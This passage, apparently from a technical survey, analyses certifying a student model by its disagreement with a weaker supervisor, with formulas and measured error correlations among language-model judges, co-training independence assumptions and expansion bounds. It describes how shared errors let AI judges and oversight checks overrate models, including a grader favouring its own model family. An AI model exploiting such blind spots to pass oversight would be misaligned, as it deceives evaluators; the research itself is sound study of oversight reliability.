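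To separate the judges' evidence, Corrada-Emmanuel tried about 100 of the 200,200 ways to divide the features before settling on one. Measuring how strongly the judges' errors are correlated requires true labels. He notes that for some tasks it may be impossible to train three judges with independent errors.

The equations can also show that the assumption is false. Every share in a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so a solution with an irrational square root cannot be correct. This check is too sensitive to test whether the views are conditionally independent, because chance alone produces small correlations in almost any finite test. The solutions were irrational in all of his experiments, including those with accurate estimates. An estimated share below zero or above one is a more useful warning.

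### Judging language-model judges

Language models now often grade other models' answers, and several recent methods assess these graders without an answer key. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) assumes a particular form of dependence between judges instead of conditional independence. It attributes this dependence to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single decision by a panel from the variation between items, between judges and under small changes to the input. This works only if consistent decisions tend to be right, but judges with a common blind spot can be consistently wrong.

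*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses only logic and makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. If two judges give different labels on 26% of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each dispute, so they cannot both have error rates below 13%. For longer lists of labels, the method goes through every possible composition of the answer key and checks whether all judges could meet a required accuracy. If no composition allows this, at least one judge falls short, but the method cannot identify which one.

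His example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators each graded every comparison as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. He concludes that the two graders cannot both be right more than half the time on every grade. The published counts do not support this. An answer key with 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties fits the counts and puts both graders above 50% on all three grades, so the alarm should not have gone off. Even a correct alarm of this kind can detect poor judges only when they disagree, since two judges that always agree could both be perfect.

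## What shared errors do to the certificate

When a student and its supervisor make the same mistake, they agree. Shared mistakes therefore lower the disagreement rate and can make a poor student look like a good one. As in the previous section, with two labels D is the sum of the error rates minus twice the share of joint errors, and that share is e_S·e_W plus the error covariance κ. Hence

D = e_S + e_W − 2e_S·e_W − 2κ.

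This identity holds for any two binary classifiers, whatever evidence they use. If we know e_W and κ, we can solve it for the student's error rate:

e_S = (D + 2κ − e_W)/(1 − 2e_W).

Setting e_S below e_W gives the corrected test. For a supervisor that is right more than half the time, the student is better exactly when

D + 2κ < 2e_W(1 − e_W).

Anyone who wrongly assumes that κ is zero understates e_S by 2κ/(1 − 2e_W). If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases, each percentage point of κ makes the student look 3.3 percentage points more accurate than it is. This rises to 10 percentage points if the supervisor is wrong on 40% of cases.

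In the previous section's example, the student had copied some of its supervisor's mistakes. The student's error rate was 10%, the supervisor's was 20%, and both were wrong on 8% of cases, so D was 14% and κ was 6 points. Without κ, the formula gives the student an impossible error rate of −10%. With κ, it gives the correct rate, (0.14 + 0.12 − 0.20)/0.60 = 10%.

### How much dependence a certificate can survive

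Ignoring a positive κ can make a student look better than its supervisor when it is worse, but never the reverse. Suppose that e_W is 20% and D is 26%. If their errors were independent, the student's error rate would be 10%. But the threshold for D is 32%, so the student is better than its supervisor only if κ is below 3 points.

Most studies report the correlation between errors, which is κ divided by √(e_S(1 − e_S)·e_W(1 − e_W)). It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. For two classifiers that are both wrong on 20% of cases, the divisor is 16%, so a κ of 3 percentage points gives a correlation of only 0.19. At that correlation, a student no better than its supervisor could produce D = 26%. At a correlation of 0.375, it would disagree with the supervisor on 20% of cases, the same as a perfect student.

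The upper limit e_S ≤ D is less fragile. Subtracting e_S from D leaves the supervisor's error rate minus twice the share of cases on which both are wrong. So the limit holds as long as the student repeats no more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, even if their errors aren't independent. The student that copied repeated 40% of them, and its error rate of 10% was below D. In scenario C of the first section, the student repeated 86% of the supervisor's mistakes, and its error rate was 35% although D was 10%.

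### Classifiers that favour the same class

In an example in the first section, κ was positive although the errors were independent within each class, because both classifiers tended to miss positives. For the general formula, let α again be the share of positives that a classifier misses, β the share of negatives that it mislabels, and p the share of positives. Averaging the products of the two classifiers' error rates over the classes and subtracting e_W·e_S leaves

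κ = p(1 − p)(α_W − β_W)(α_S − β_S).

So κ is positive whenever both classifiers err more often in the same class.

This explains why the uncorrected test accepted the useless student that calls every web page "other". With p at 20%, α − β is 0.65 for the supervisor and 1 for the student, so κ is 0.16 × 0.65 × 1, or 10.4 points. The two disagree on only 10% of pages, but D + 2κ is 30.8%, above the threshold of 29.5%, so the corrected test rightly shows that the student is worse.

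If the student and supervisor have opposite biases, κ is negative, and leaving it out makes the student look worse than it is. Suppose another student finds every course page but mislabels 10% of the others, so its error rate is 8%. It disagrees with the same supervisor on 25.2% of pages, and without κ the formula gives an error rate of 11%.

### Cases that are hard for both classifiers

Errors can coincide just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, the student and the supervisor are equally accurate, and their errors are independent within each half.

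| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student wrong | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Supervisor wrong | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 12.25% | 6.25% |
| Disagreement | 9.5% | 45.5% | 27.5% |

Both are wrong on 6.25% of cases, but if their errors were independent over all cases, that figure would be 4%, so κ is 2.25 points. Ignoring κ gives an estimated student error rate of (0.275 − 0.20)/0.60, or 12.5%, well below the supervisor's 20%. Adding 2κ to D gives 32%, which is exactly the threshold, so the student and supervisor tie on the corrected test.

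Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical systems more reliable by having several people write the same program independently. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) describes the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the share of programmers whose version would fail on it.

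1. Choose two programmers at random. Because the choices are independent, both versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)².
2. Average over the inputs that occur in use. The probability that both fail is the average of θ².
3. Each version alone fails with a probability equal to the average of θ, so independence predicts the square of that average.
4. The difference between these two numbers is the variance of θ.

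Expected κ is therefore the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In the table, difficulty is 15 points above or below its average, so its variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, the same 2.25 points as before. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under conditions chosen at random. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

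Rare failures can still be strongly dependent. In one of their numerical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. An average version fails on 0.02% of inputs. By the variance formula, two versions fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas 5 would be enough if failures were independent.

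A student and its supervisor each have their own difficulty function because they are not random draws from one population. κ is the covariance of these two functions, plus any further link between their errors, such as copying. If the views are conditionally independent, the difficulty of x1 for the supervisor is independent of the difficulty of x2 for the student within a class, so the covariance disappears except for any shared class bias. The covariance remains if something affects both views, such as a poor recording that spoils both the picture and the sound of a broadcast.

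Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

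Each version was very reliable on its own, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 test cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. One version failed on 323 cases, and a particular version from the other university failed on all of the same cases. If those two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

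Supporters of the method had argued that engineers could test two versions on many inputs without working out the correct outputs, because agreement would show that both were right. Certifying a student by its agreement with a supervisor uses the same reasoning. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same mistake. For example, four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

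### Measured dependence among language models

Several studies have measured how often language models err on the same cases. They usually convert the average correlation ρ among k judges into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much from case to case as that of the k judges. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

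In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges are worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% expected under independence.

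Different prompts and more random sampling hardly changed these results. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the highest was between models from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a larger panel on the same kind of task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* On three sets of 1,000 items, 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, which implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes at judging whether online comments are toxic, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58.

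Lower correlations are possible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models (models anyone can download) with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

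The researchers also tested more capable models on 400 pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The error correlation between six highly capable models and the five open-weight ones was only 0.07.

### What these correlations would do to a certificate

The following table uses the identity to show how each correlation would affect a certificate. The student and supervisor choose between two labels, and each is wrong on 20% of cases. The last column gives the error rate someone would calculate for the student if they knew e_W but assumed independent errors.

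| Judges with this correlation | Correlation | Disagreement rate | Student's apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent errors) | 0 | 32% | 20% |
| Highly capable with open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 30% | 16% |
| Ten open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 25% | 9% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 19.5% | −1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 14% | −10% |

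A correlation of 0.21 makes a student that is no better than its supervisor appear to have less than half the supervisor's error rate. At a correlation of 0.39, the student's estimated error rate is −1%, which a researcher could easily attribute to sampling error and take to mean that the student is perfect. A correlation of 0.56 is in a way less dangerous, because an estimate of −10% shows that something is wrong with the assumptions.

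The problem also affects highly accurate models. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of cases, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, disagree on only 6.5% of cases, so the supposed upper limit D is lower than either judge's actual error rate.

The pairing of a highly capable model with an open-weight one is closest to a strong student with a weak supervisor. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the capable models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the open-weight ones on about 34%. With these error rates and a correlation of 0.07, D would be 35.4%. The test would correctly show that the student is better, but it would estimate the student's error rate at 4.5%, less than half the true figure. Even a small κ matters here because, with a supervisor this weak, each point of κ lowers the estimate of the student's error rate by about six points.

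A student trained on its supervisor's labels may also depend on the supervisor more than two separately developed judges depend on each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. For each task, they also trained the same student models on true labels. In cases that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was wrong 28% of the time, even though the same model could learn the correct answer. Copying is the obvious explanation, though some of these errors may have other causes.

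Goel and colleagues found that students also learned less from supervisors that resembled them. They measured similarity before training, as agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance. With two labels, and ignoring the models' confidence, this is the fraction of the expected disagreement that shared errors remove. The correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after they allowed for the initial gap in accuracy. A supervisor that makes different mistakes is therefore useful for both teaching the student and checking it.

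### When there are more than two labels

With more labels, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree. If s is the share of their joint errors in which they give the same wrong answer, then

D = e_S + e_W − (1 + s) · P(both wrong).

With two labels, s is always 1, which gives the earlier identity. A lower s helps because more of the joint errors show up as disagreement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured s for hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. The rate in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* was higher still, at 87% (see the first section), and the wrong answers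 often matched because one wrong option was particularly attractive.

Suppose the student and supervisor are each wrong on 20% of cases with a correlation of 0.21, so that both are wrong on 7.4%. If their wrong answers matched on only a third of those cases, they would disagree on 30% of all cases. With an 87% match, disagreement falls to 26%, close to the 25% they would have with only two labels. Extra labels therefore help little if the models tend to give the same wrong answers.

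### Why the models err together

How hard the items are for people explains only a small part of the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This preserves the effect of that difficulty but breaks any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

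The same study simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the labels that the 100 annotators gave each item. These simulated annotators share only the item, like the programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16. The correlations between language models on the same tasks were 0.33 to 0.39.

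An item that is easy for people may still be hard for language models, so Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of the open-weight models. Adjusting for this difficulty left the average correlation among the highly capable models almost unchanged on one data set, at 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The capable models seem to find different cases hard than the open-weight models do. Any shared error lowers D, so its cause does not matter for the certificate.

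Using models from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture, but that accurate models tend to share errors even without these links. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Harder questions do not fully explain the trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

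Shared errors can reverse a ranking. When Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B grade answers without a key, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%. The previous section described the same danger for a third judge T that is related to the student.

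Adding more judges does not necessarily help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* constructs a case in which every judge is better than chance, but most of them err together with a fixed probability. A method that assumes the judges are independent then keeps making mistakes no matter how many judges are added.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the measured correlation may come from the answer keys. When the key is wrong and two models are both right, grading counts this as a joint error. Suppose two models err independently on 10% of cases each, and the key is wrong on a random 5%. With two possible labels, each model's measured error rate is 14%, and the models appear to be wrong together on 5% of cases, instead of the 2% expected from independent errors at that rate. The measured errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25, even though the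 models' actual errors are independent.

The effect is largest for accurate models, which have few real errors. If two models each had a measured error rate of 8%, a key that was wrong on a random 4% of cases would produce a correlation of about 0.43 between their measured errors, even if their real errors were independent. The 0.56 correlation among the most capable judges could therefore come partly from errors in the key.

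Less accurate judges are less affected by errors in the reference labels. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the correlation among the ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine models together were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label. This implies a correlation of about 0.30, so doubtful labels cannot explain most of the dependence in that study.

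### Confident mistakes

As the section on bounds showed, a supervisor's most confident labels can give a much tighter limit on the student's error, but only if the student does not repeat the mistakes in those labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria.

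The researchers took the 84 rating errors about which a decision model called Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven data sets. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer in other cases with the same criterion and the same true label. This baseline already allows for a shared tendency to favour certain answers. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

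If a student repeated its supervisor's confident mistakes this often, disagreements on the confident labels would reveal few of those mistakes. But some of them may not be real mistakes, because in data sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on most of the items counted as Jev's confident errors.

### Judges that see the same evidence

In all of these studies, the judges saw the same case in full. The results show how dependent errors are when judges share evidence, but not how much separating the evidence would reduce κ. Jev and the language models differ in design but read the same texts, so a misleading passage could mislead them all. With separate views, a passage that only the supervisor sees cannot mislead the student directly. Misconceptions from shared training data might still cause shared errors if they affect how both models read their own views. A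 later section discusses designs that try to prevent this.

Changing how a question is presented is not enough to separate the evidence. Li and colleagues asked their judges the same questions again with the answer options reordered. For one judge at a time, they substituted the new answers and measured how closely that judge's departures from the human labels matched those of the other judges. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the match was closer than it would have been if the judge had changed its answers independently at the same rate. In 37 comparisons, it was even closer than with the original answers.

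## Weaker assumptions than conditional independence

Evidence from separate sources is rarely independent, even within a class. For example, the picture and sound of a news broadcast both change when the programme moves from the studio to the street. A certificate can remain valid under some dependence between the views if we can quantify it. Several researchers have proposed conditions that limit dependence without ruling it out, and these conditions differ in how much we can still conclude from a disagreement rate.

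### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, refined the analysis of co-training and showed that it relies on a different independence assumption from the Yarowsky algorithm, an earlier method for telling apart the senses of a word. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, credit Abney with a condition called weak dependence. Let A be any set of values of x1 and B any set of values of x2. Within a class, weak dependence requires that

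P(x2 in B | x1 in A) ≥ α · P(x2 in B)

for some α above zero. (This α is not the miss rate of earlier sections.) If α is 0.5, learning x1 can at most halve the probability of anything in x2. If α is 1, the views are conditionally independent: the inequality also applies to the values outside B, so the probability of B can neither fall nor rise.

A bound on the student's error follows in two steps. Let a be the supervisor's error rate within a class, b the student's, and D_y their disagreement rate there. Take A to be the values of x1 on which W is right, and B the values of x2 on which S is wrong. Then S alone is wrong on at least α · b(1 − a) of the class. Every such case is a disagreement, so

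b ≤ D_y / (α(1 − a)).

For example, if W is right on 90% of a class, the student disagrees with W on 10% of it, and α is 0.5, then the student is wrong on at most 22% of the class.

The same reasoning applies to the cases on which only W is wrong. Adding the two kinds of disagreement gives

D_y ≥ α(a + b − 2ab).

The two classifiers therefore disagree at least α times as often as they would with independent errors, so we can reuse the earlier results with D/α in place of D. The limit e_S ≤ D becomes e_S ≤ D/α, as long as the student is right on more than half of each class. We can still establish that condition from agreement, up to a label swap, if S disagrees with W on less than a fraction α/2 of the examples W assigns to each label.

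Weak dependence can also rank the two classifiers. If W errs at the same known rate in both classes, the student is better whenever

D < 2α · e_W(1 − e_W).

The table shows the limit on the student's error rate for e_W = 20% and D = 26%.

| α | Student's error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 29% |

The proof of improvement fails once α drops to about 0.81. For this supervisor, the test is useless if α is 0.625 or less, because any student that satisfies the assumption would then disagree too often to pass.

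These values are hard to achieve. When two classifiers have the same error rate in a class, α can be at most one minus the correlation between their errors. The nine language-model judges in the previous section had an average correlation of 0.39. If that correlation also held within each class, α would be at most 0.61.

Learning is possible under much more dependence than ranking is. Suppose a supervisor is confident about a few positive cases, and a student trains on them until it misses at most 1% of such cases. If α is 0.1, Balcan and colleagues' argument implies that after one round of training the student misses at most 10% of all positives, however small the confident set was. *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning a flat boundary in this setting, provided that the data are centred on the origin and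 leave a gap around the boundary.

*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) instead uses "weak dependence" to mean that two clusters of cases, one from each view, occur together at most τ times as often as independence would predict. If we apply the same limit to mistakes within a class, S and W are both wrong on at most τ · ab of the class. For e_W = 20% and D = 26%, the student is better than the supervisor if τ is below 1.75.

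The two versions can differ greatly when mistakes are rare. If each classifier is wrong on 1% of a class and half of their mistakes coincide, those mistakes are compatible with an α of 0.5, but τ must be at least 50.

### Expansion

Under weak dependence, every kind of evidence in one view must sometimes occur with every kind in the other. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails but co-training can still work. In each view, the cases fall into many equally common clusters, and all the cases in a cluster have the same label. Each x1 cluster occurs with only three of the x2 clusters. Given a case's x1 cluster, every other x2 cluster has probability zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition.

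A learner that knows about the clusters can still spread a label through the class. From one labelled case, it can label the whole x1 cluster containing that case, then the three x2 clusters linked to that cluster, then the other x1 clusters linked to those. This works unless some group of clusters has few or no links to the rest of the class.

Expansion rules out such isolated groups. Let A be any set of x1 values and B any set of x2 values, again within one class. A case can fall in both sets, in neither, or in exactly one of them. The class is ε-expanding if

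P(exactly one) ≥ ε · min[P(both), P(neither)].

Weak dependence implies expansion with an ε of at least α, and conditional independence implies it with ε = 2. But expansion can also hold when the views are nearly copies of each other. In another of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view of a positive case is a point in a d-dimensional box, and x2 is x1 with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn. These views expand with an ε on the order of 1/d.

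Balcan and colleagues prove that expansion of the positive class is enough for this version of co-training:

1. Start with rules that confidently label some of the positives, covering a share ρ of them in at least one view.
2. Collect unlabelled cases on which at least one of the two current classifiers is confident.
3. Train a new classifier for each view, treating all these cases as positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then label a case positive if either classifier is confident about it.

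The procedure takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε_fin) + 1/(ερ) rounds to reach an error rate of ε_fin. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 10% and a target error rate of 1%, that is roughly 150 rounds, ignoring constants. In each round, the new classifiers may miss at most ε·ε_fin/8, or 0.0125%, of the kind of cases they trained on. The share of the class on which both classifiers are confident grows by at least a factor of 1 + ε/2 per round while it is smaller than the share on which both are unsure. After that, the remaining share halves about every 8/ε rounds.

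The theorem also requires that the learners never be wrong when they are confident. A learner can meet this requirement if, for instance, the positives fill a box and the learner draws the smallest box around the positives it has seen. A supervisor whose labels are sometimes wrong does not meet it.

Balcan and colleagues simulated what happens when the two views sometimes point to different labels. They created 10,000 clusters in each view, half of them positive, and linked each cluster in the first view to three in the second. Each link led to a cluster of the wrong class with probability 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The classifiers' coverage of the positives grew exponentially at first, and their mistaken coverage of the negatives did the same after a delay. Accuracy rose until the share of positives reached roughly equaled the share of negatives not yet reached, then fell. If the process continued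 until the positive label reached every cluster, the two classifiers would agree on every case and be wrong on half of them.

### What agreement establishes under expansion

To get a bound from expansion, let A be the x1 values on which W is wrong and B the x2 values on which S is wrong. A case in exactly one of these sets is a disagreement. If the classifiers are both right on more of the class than they are both wrong on, the definition gives

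P(both wrong) ≤ D_y/ε.

The student may also be the one that is wrong in every disagreement, so its error rate in the class is at most D_y(1 + 1/ε). With 2% disagreement and ε = 0.1, both classifiers could be wrong on the same 20% of the class and the student on another 2%, giving the student an error rate of 22%. Even with ε = 2, the value for conditional independence, this bound is 3%, while the direct argument gives 2%.

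Expansion cannot show which classifier is better, because its definition is symmetric in the two views. In the example, the student could be wrong on 22% and the supervisor on 20%, or the other way round.

Knowing the supervisor's error rate hardly helps. Suppose W is wrong on 20% of each class and S disagrees with it on 20%. Under independence, the student would be perfect. For any ε up to 1, the expansion inequality also allows a student that is wrong on 40%, because it repeats all of W's mistakes and adds as many of its own. With ε = 0.1, we could conclude that the student is better only if D were between 1.82% and 1.90%. A lower D would contradict the expansion assumption, and with a higher D we couldn't tell which is more accurate.

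### Independence within subtypes of a label

Steinhardt and Liang relax independence by dividing each label into subtypes. People write the digit 4 with either an open or a closed top. If one part of the image suggests a closed top, the other parts probably fit a closed top too, even when we know that the digit is a 4. Steinhardt and Liang therefore require the views to be independent only once we know the subtype, a mediating variable z that determines the label.

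With two views, e_S ≤ D still holds if the student is right on at least half of every subtype, because the argument for a class also applies to a subtype. But if both classifiers misread every 4 with a closed top in the same way, they never disagree on those images, so these mistakes add nothing to D.

The ranking test from a known e_W is less reliable. The easy and hard cases in the previous section were subtypes in this sense, and the formula for independent errors made a student that only tied with its supervisor look clearly better.

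With a third judge and unlimited data, Steinhardt and Liang's three-view method still recovers the error rates exactly, and so ranks the student against the supervisor. It needs no record of each case's subtype, because it treats each subtype as a separate class and then adds up the subtypes that belong to each label.

The method requires each view to produce at least as many different outputs as there are subtypes, and no subtype's average outputs may be a weighted combination of the others'. A judge that answers only "4" or "not 4" cannot separate three subtypes, so it would have to supply further scores. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of subtypes, so dividing each of ten digits into two styles would take about eight times as many cases.

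The label swap also becomes harder to resolve, because the calculation finds the subtypes but not which of them share a label. If a university's web pages fall into course, faculty and student pages, someone still has to say that faculty and student pages both count as "other".

### Expansion without separate views

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student and supervisor read the same text, so there was no second view. Lang and colleagues adapt expansion to this case by using neighbours, which are similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same film review.

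Suppose W mislabels a review but labels some of its paraphrases correctly. A student that has learned the right label for the paraphrases, and gives similar reviews the same label, will also get the original review right. Expansion ensures that enough of W's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours. Roughly, if the student is right on a given share of the correctly labelled cases in a class, the neighbours of those cases must include at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.8, if the student is right on half of the correctly labelled cases, their neighbours must include at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. Only sets of cases that could arise from a student of the chosen type have to meet this condition, and very small sets are exempt.

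Lang and colleagues prove that, within a class,

b ≤ D_y + a(1 − 3c/2) + 2ar/(1 − 2a),

where r is the share of cases whose neighbours do not all get the same label from the student. The theorem requires a to be below one half and the student to fit W's labels reasonably well. A more general version only asks that the student give most cases the same label as most of their neighbours, but it needs a stronger form of expansion.

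If r is zero, this bound shows that the student is better than the supervisor in that class whenever D_y is below 1.5ca. When the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the class and c = 1, the threshold is 30%, close to the 32% that independence gives. The expansion condition of Balcan and colleagues treats the two classifiers alike, but c favours one side in a disagreement because it describes how the supervisor's mistakes are connected to its correct labels.

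Lang and colleagues also bound the student's error on cases where the supervisor abstains. If r and the size of the exempt sets are zero, the limit is

(D_y − ca)/(c(1 − 2a)),

where D_y and a refer to the cases W does label. This is the weak-dependence limit from earlier in this section, with c in place of α. The setting of Blum and Mitchell satisfies the conditions with c = 1, and the limit then equals the student's error rate under independence.

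How easily a student can copy its supervisor's rule depends greatly on the kind of student. Suppose the supervisor labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A student that assigns a weight to every word can reproduce this rule by using only those two words. It then agrees with the supervisor on every review the supervisor labels, but learns nothing about the others. The rule is harder to copy for a student that works from a language model's summary of the whole text.

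### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor compared how often the two words occurred, and the student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. To find neighbours, they had language models paraphrase reviews, adding or avoiding the two words as needed.

Finding the set of cases with the worst expansion is computationally intractable in general, so Lang and colleagues trained the student on many different samples, measured c for each student and took the lowest value. The true minimum could be lower. The table covers the reviews that the supervisor labelled and gives the worst error and disagreement rates from five training runs.

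| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Disagreement rate | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error rate | 4% | 35% |

The bound, from a slightly tighter version of the theorem, correctly indicates that the student is better on negative reviews. The bound is inconclusive on positive reviews, where the student was slightly worse.

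A test that assumed independent errors would have wrongly passed the student on the positive reviews. The student and supervisor disagreed on 29% of them, far below the 44% threshold for a supervisor that is wrong on 33%. However, the formula for the student's error rate gives −12%, which shows that the assumption is false.

On reviews where the supervisor abstained, the bounds on the student's error rate were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones. The actual rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

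Lang and colleagues measured expansion to test whether their theory describes real data. They needed true labels to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers, and without that separation they could not have obtained a or c. Anyone who has such labels for a sample of reviews can also use them to measure the student's error rate directly.

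## Checking independence, and what the check costs in labels

We cannot use unlabelled cases to test whether two classifiers that choose between two labels make independent errors, although such a test would make the certificate much safer. Any counts of agreement and disagreement could come from a supervisor who is never wrong and a student who makes all the mistakes. That supervisor makes no errors that the student could share, so the counts always fit a model with conditionally independent errors, however much the student has copied the supervisor.

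If we know the supervisor's error rate e_W, a negative estimate of the student's error rate can reveal dependence between their errors, but only strong dependence. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases and the student's true error rate is 10%, the estimate stays above zero until the correlation between their errors reaches 0.25.

We can test for conditional independence if each classifier can also answer "unsure". Suppose that when the supervisor labels a case positive, the student answers "positive" 80% of the time, "negative" 10% and "unsure" 10%. When the supervisor labels a case negative, the student answers "negative" 80% of the time, "positive" 10% and "unsure" 10%. Under conditional independence, these two groups of cases differ only in their mix of true classes. Since the student is unsure about 10% of both, it must also be unsure about 10% of any other mix, including the cases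 that the supervisor is unsure about. If it is unsure about 40% of those cases instead, the views are dependent, probably because some cases are hard for both.

### Three judges and four

A model that assumes three binary judges make independent errors has as many unknowns as there are independent numbers to observe, so it often has a solution even when it is false. In the earlier example of a student that copied some of its supervisor's mistakes, the true error rates of the student, the supervisor and the third judge T were 10%, 20% and 30%, but the three-judge formula gives 1%, 13% and 34%. If the classes are equally common and errors are equally frequent in both, these wrong rates exactly reproduce the frequencies of all eight combinations of labels. An observer can reject the model only if the solution contains an impossible value, such as a negative error rate.

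With a fourth judge R, there are 15 independent numbers and only nine unknowns, so the counts have to meet further conditions. The simplest of these follow from the covariance formula of Jaffe and colleagues, to which each judge contributes one factor:

cov(S, W) · cov(T, R) = cov(S, T) · cov(W, R) = cov(S, R) · cov(W, T),

because each expression contains all four judges' factors once.

Suppose R, like T, is wrong on 30% of cases, independently of the others. In the example with copying, the second and third products are both 0.077, but the first is 0.115. About 4,000 unlabelled cases would detect this difference 95% of the time. They would not show where it comes from, since shared errors between T and R would have the same effect as shared errors between S and W.

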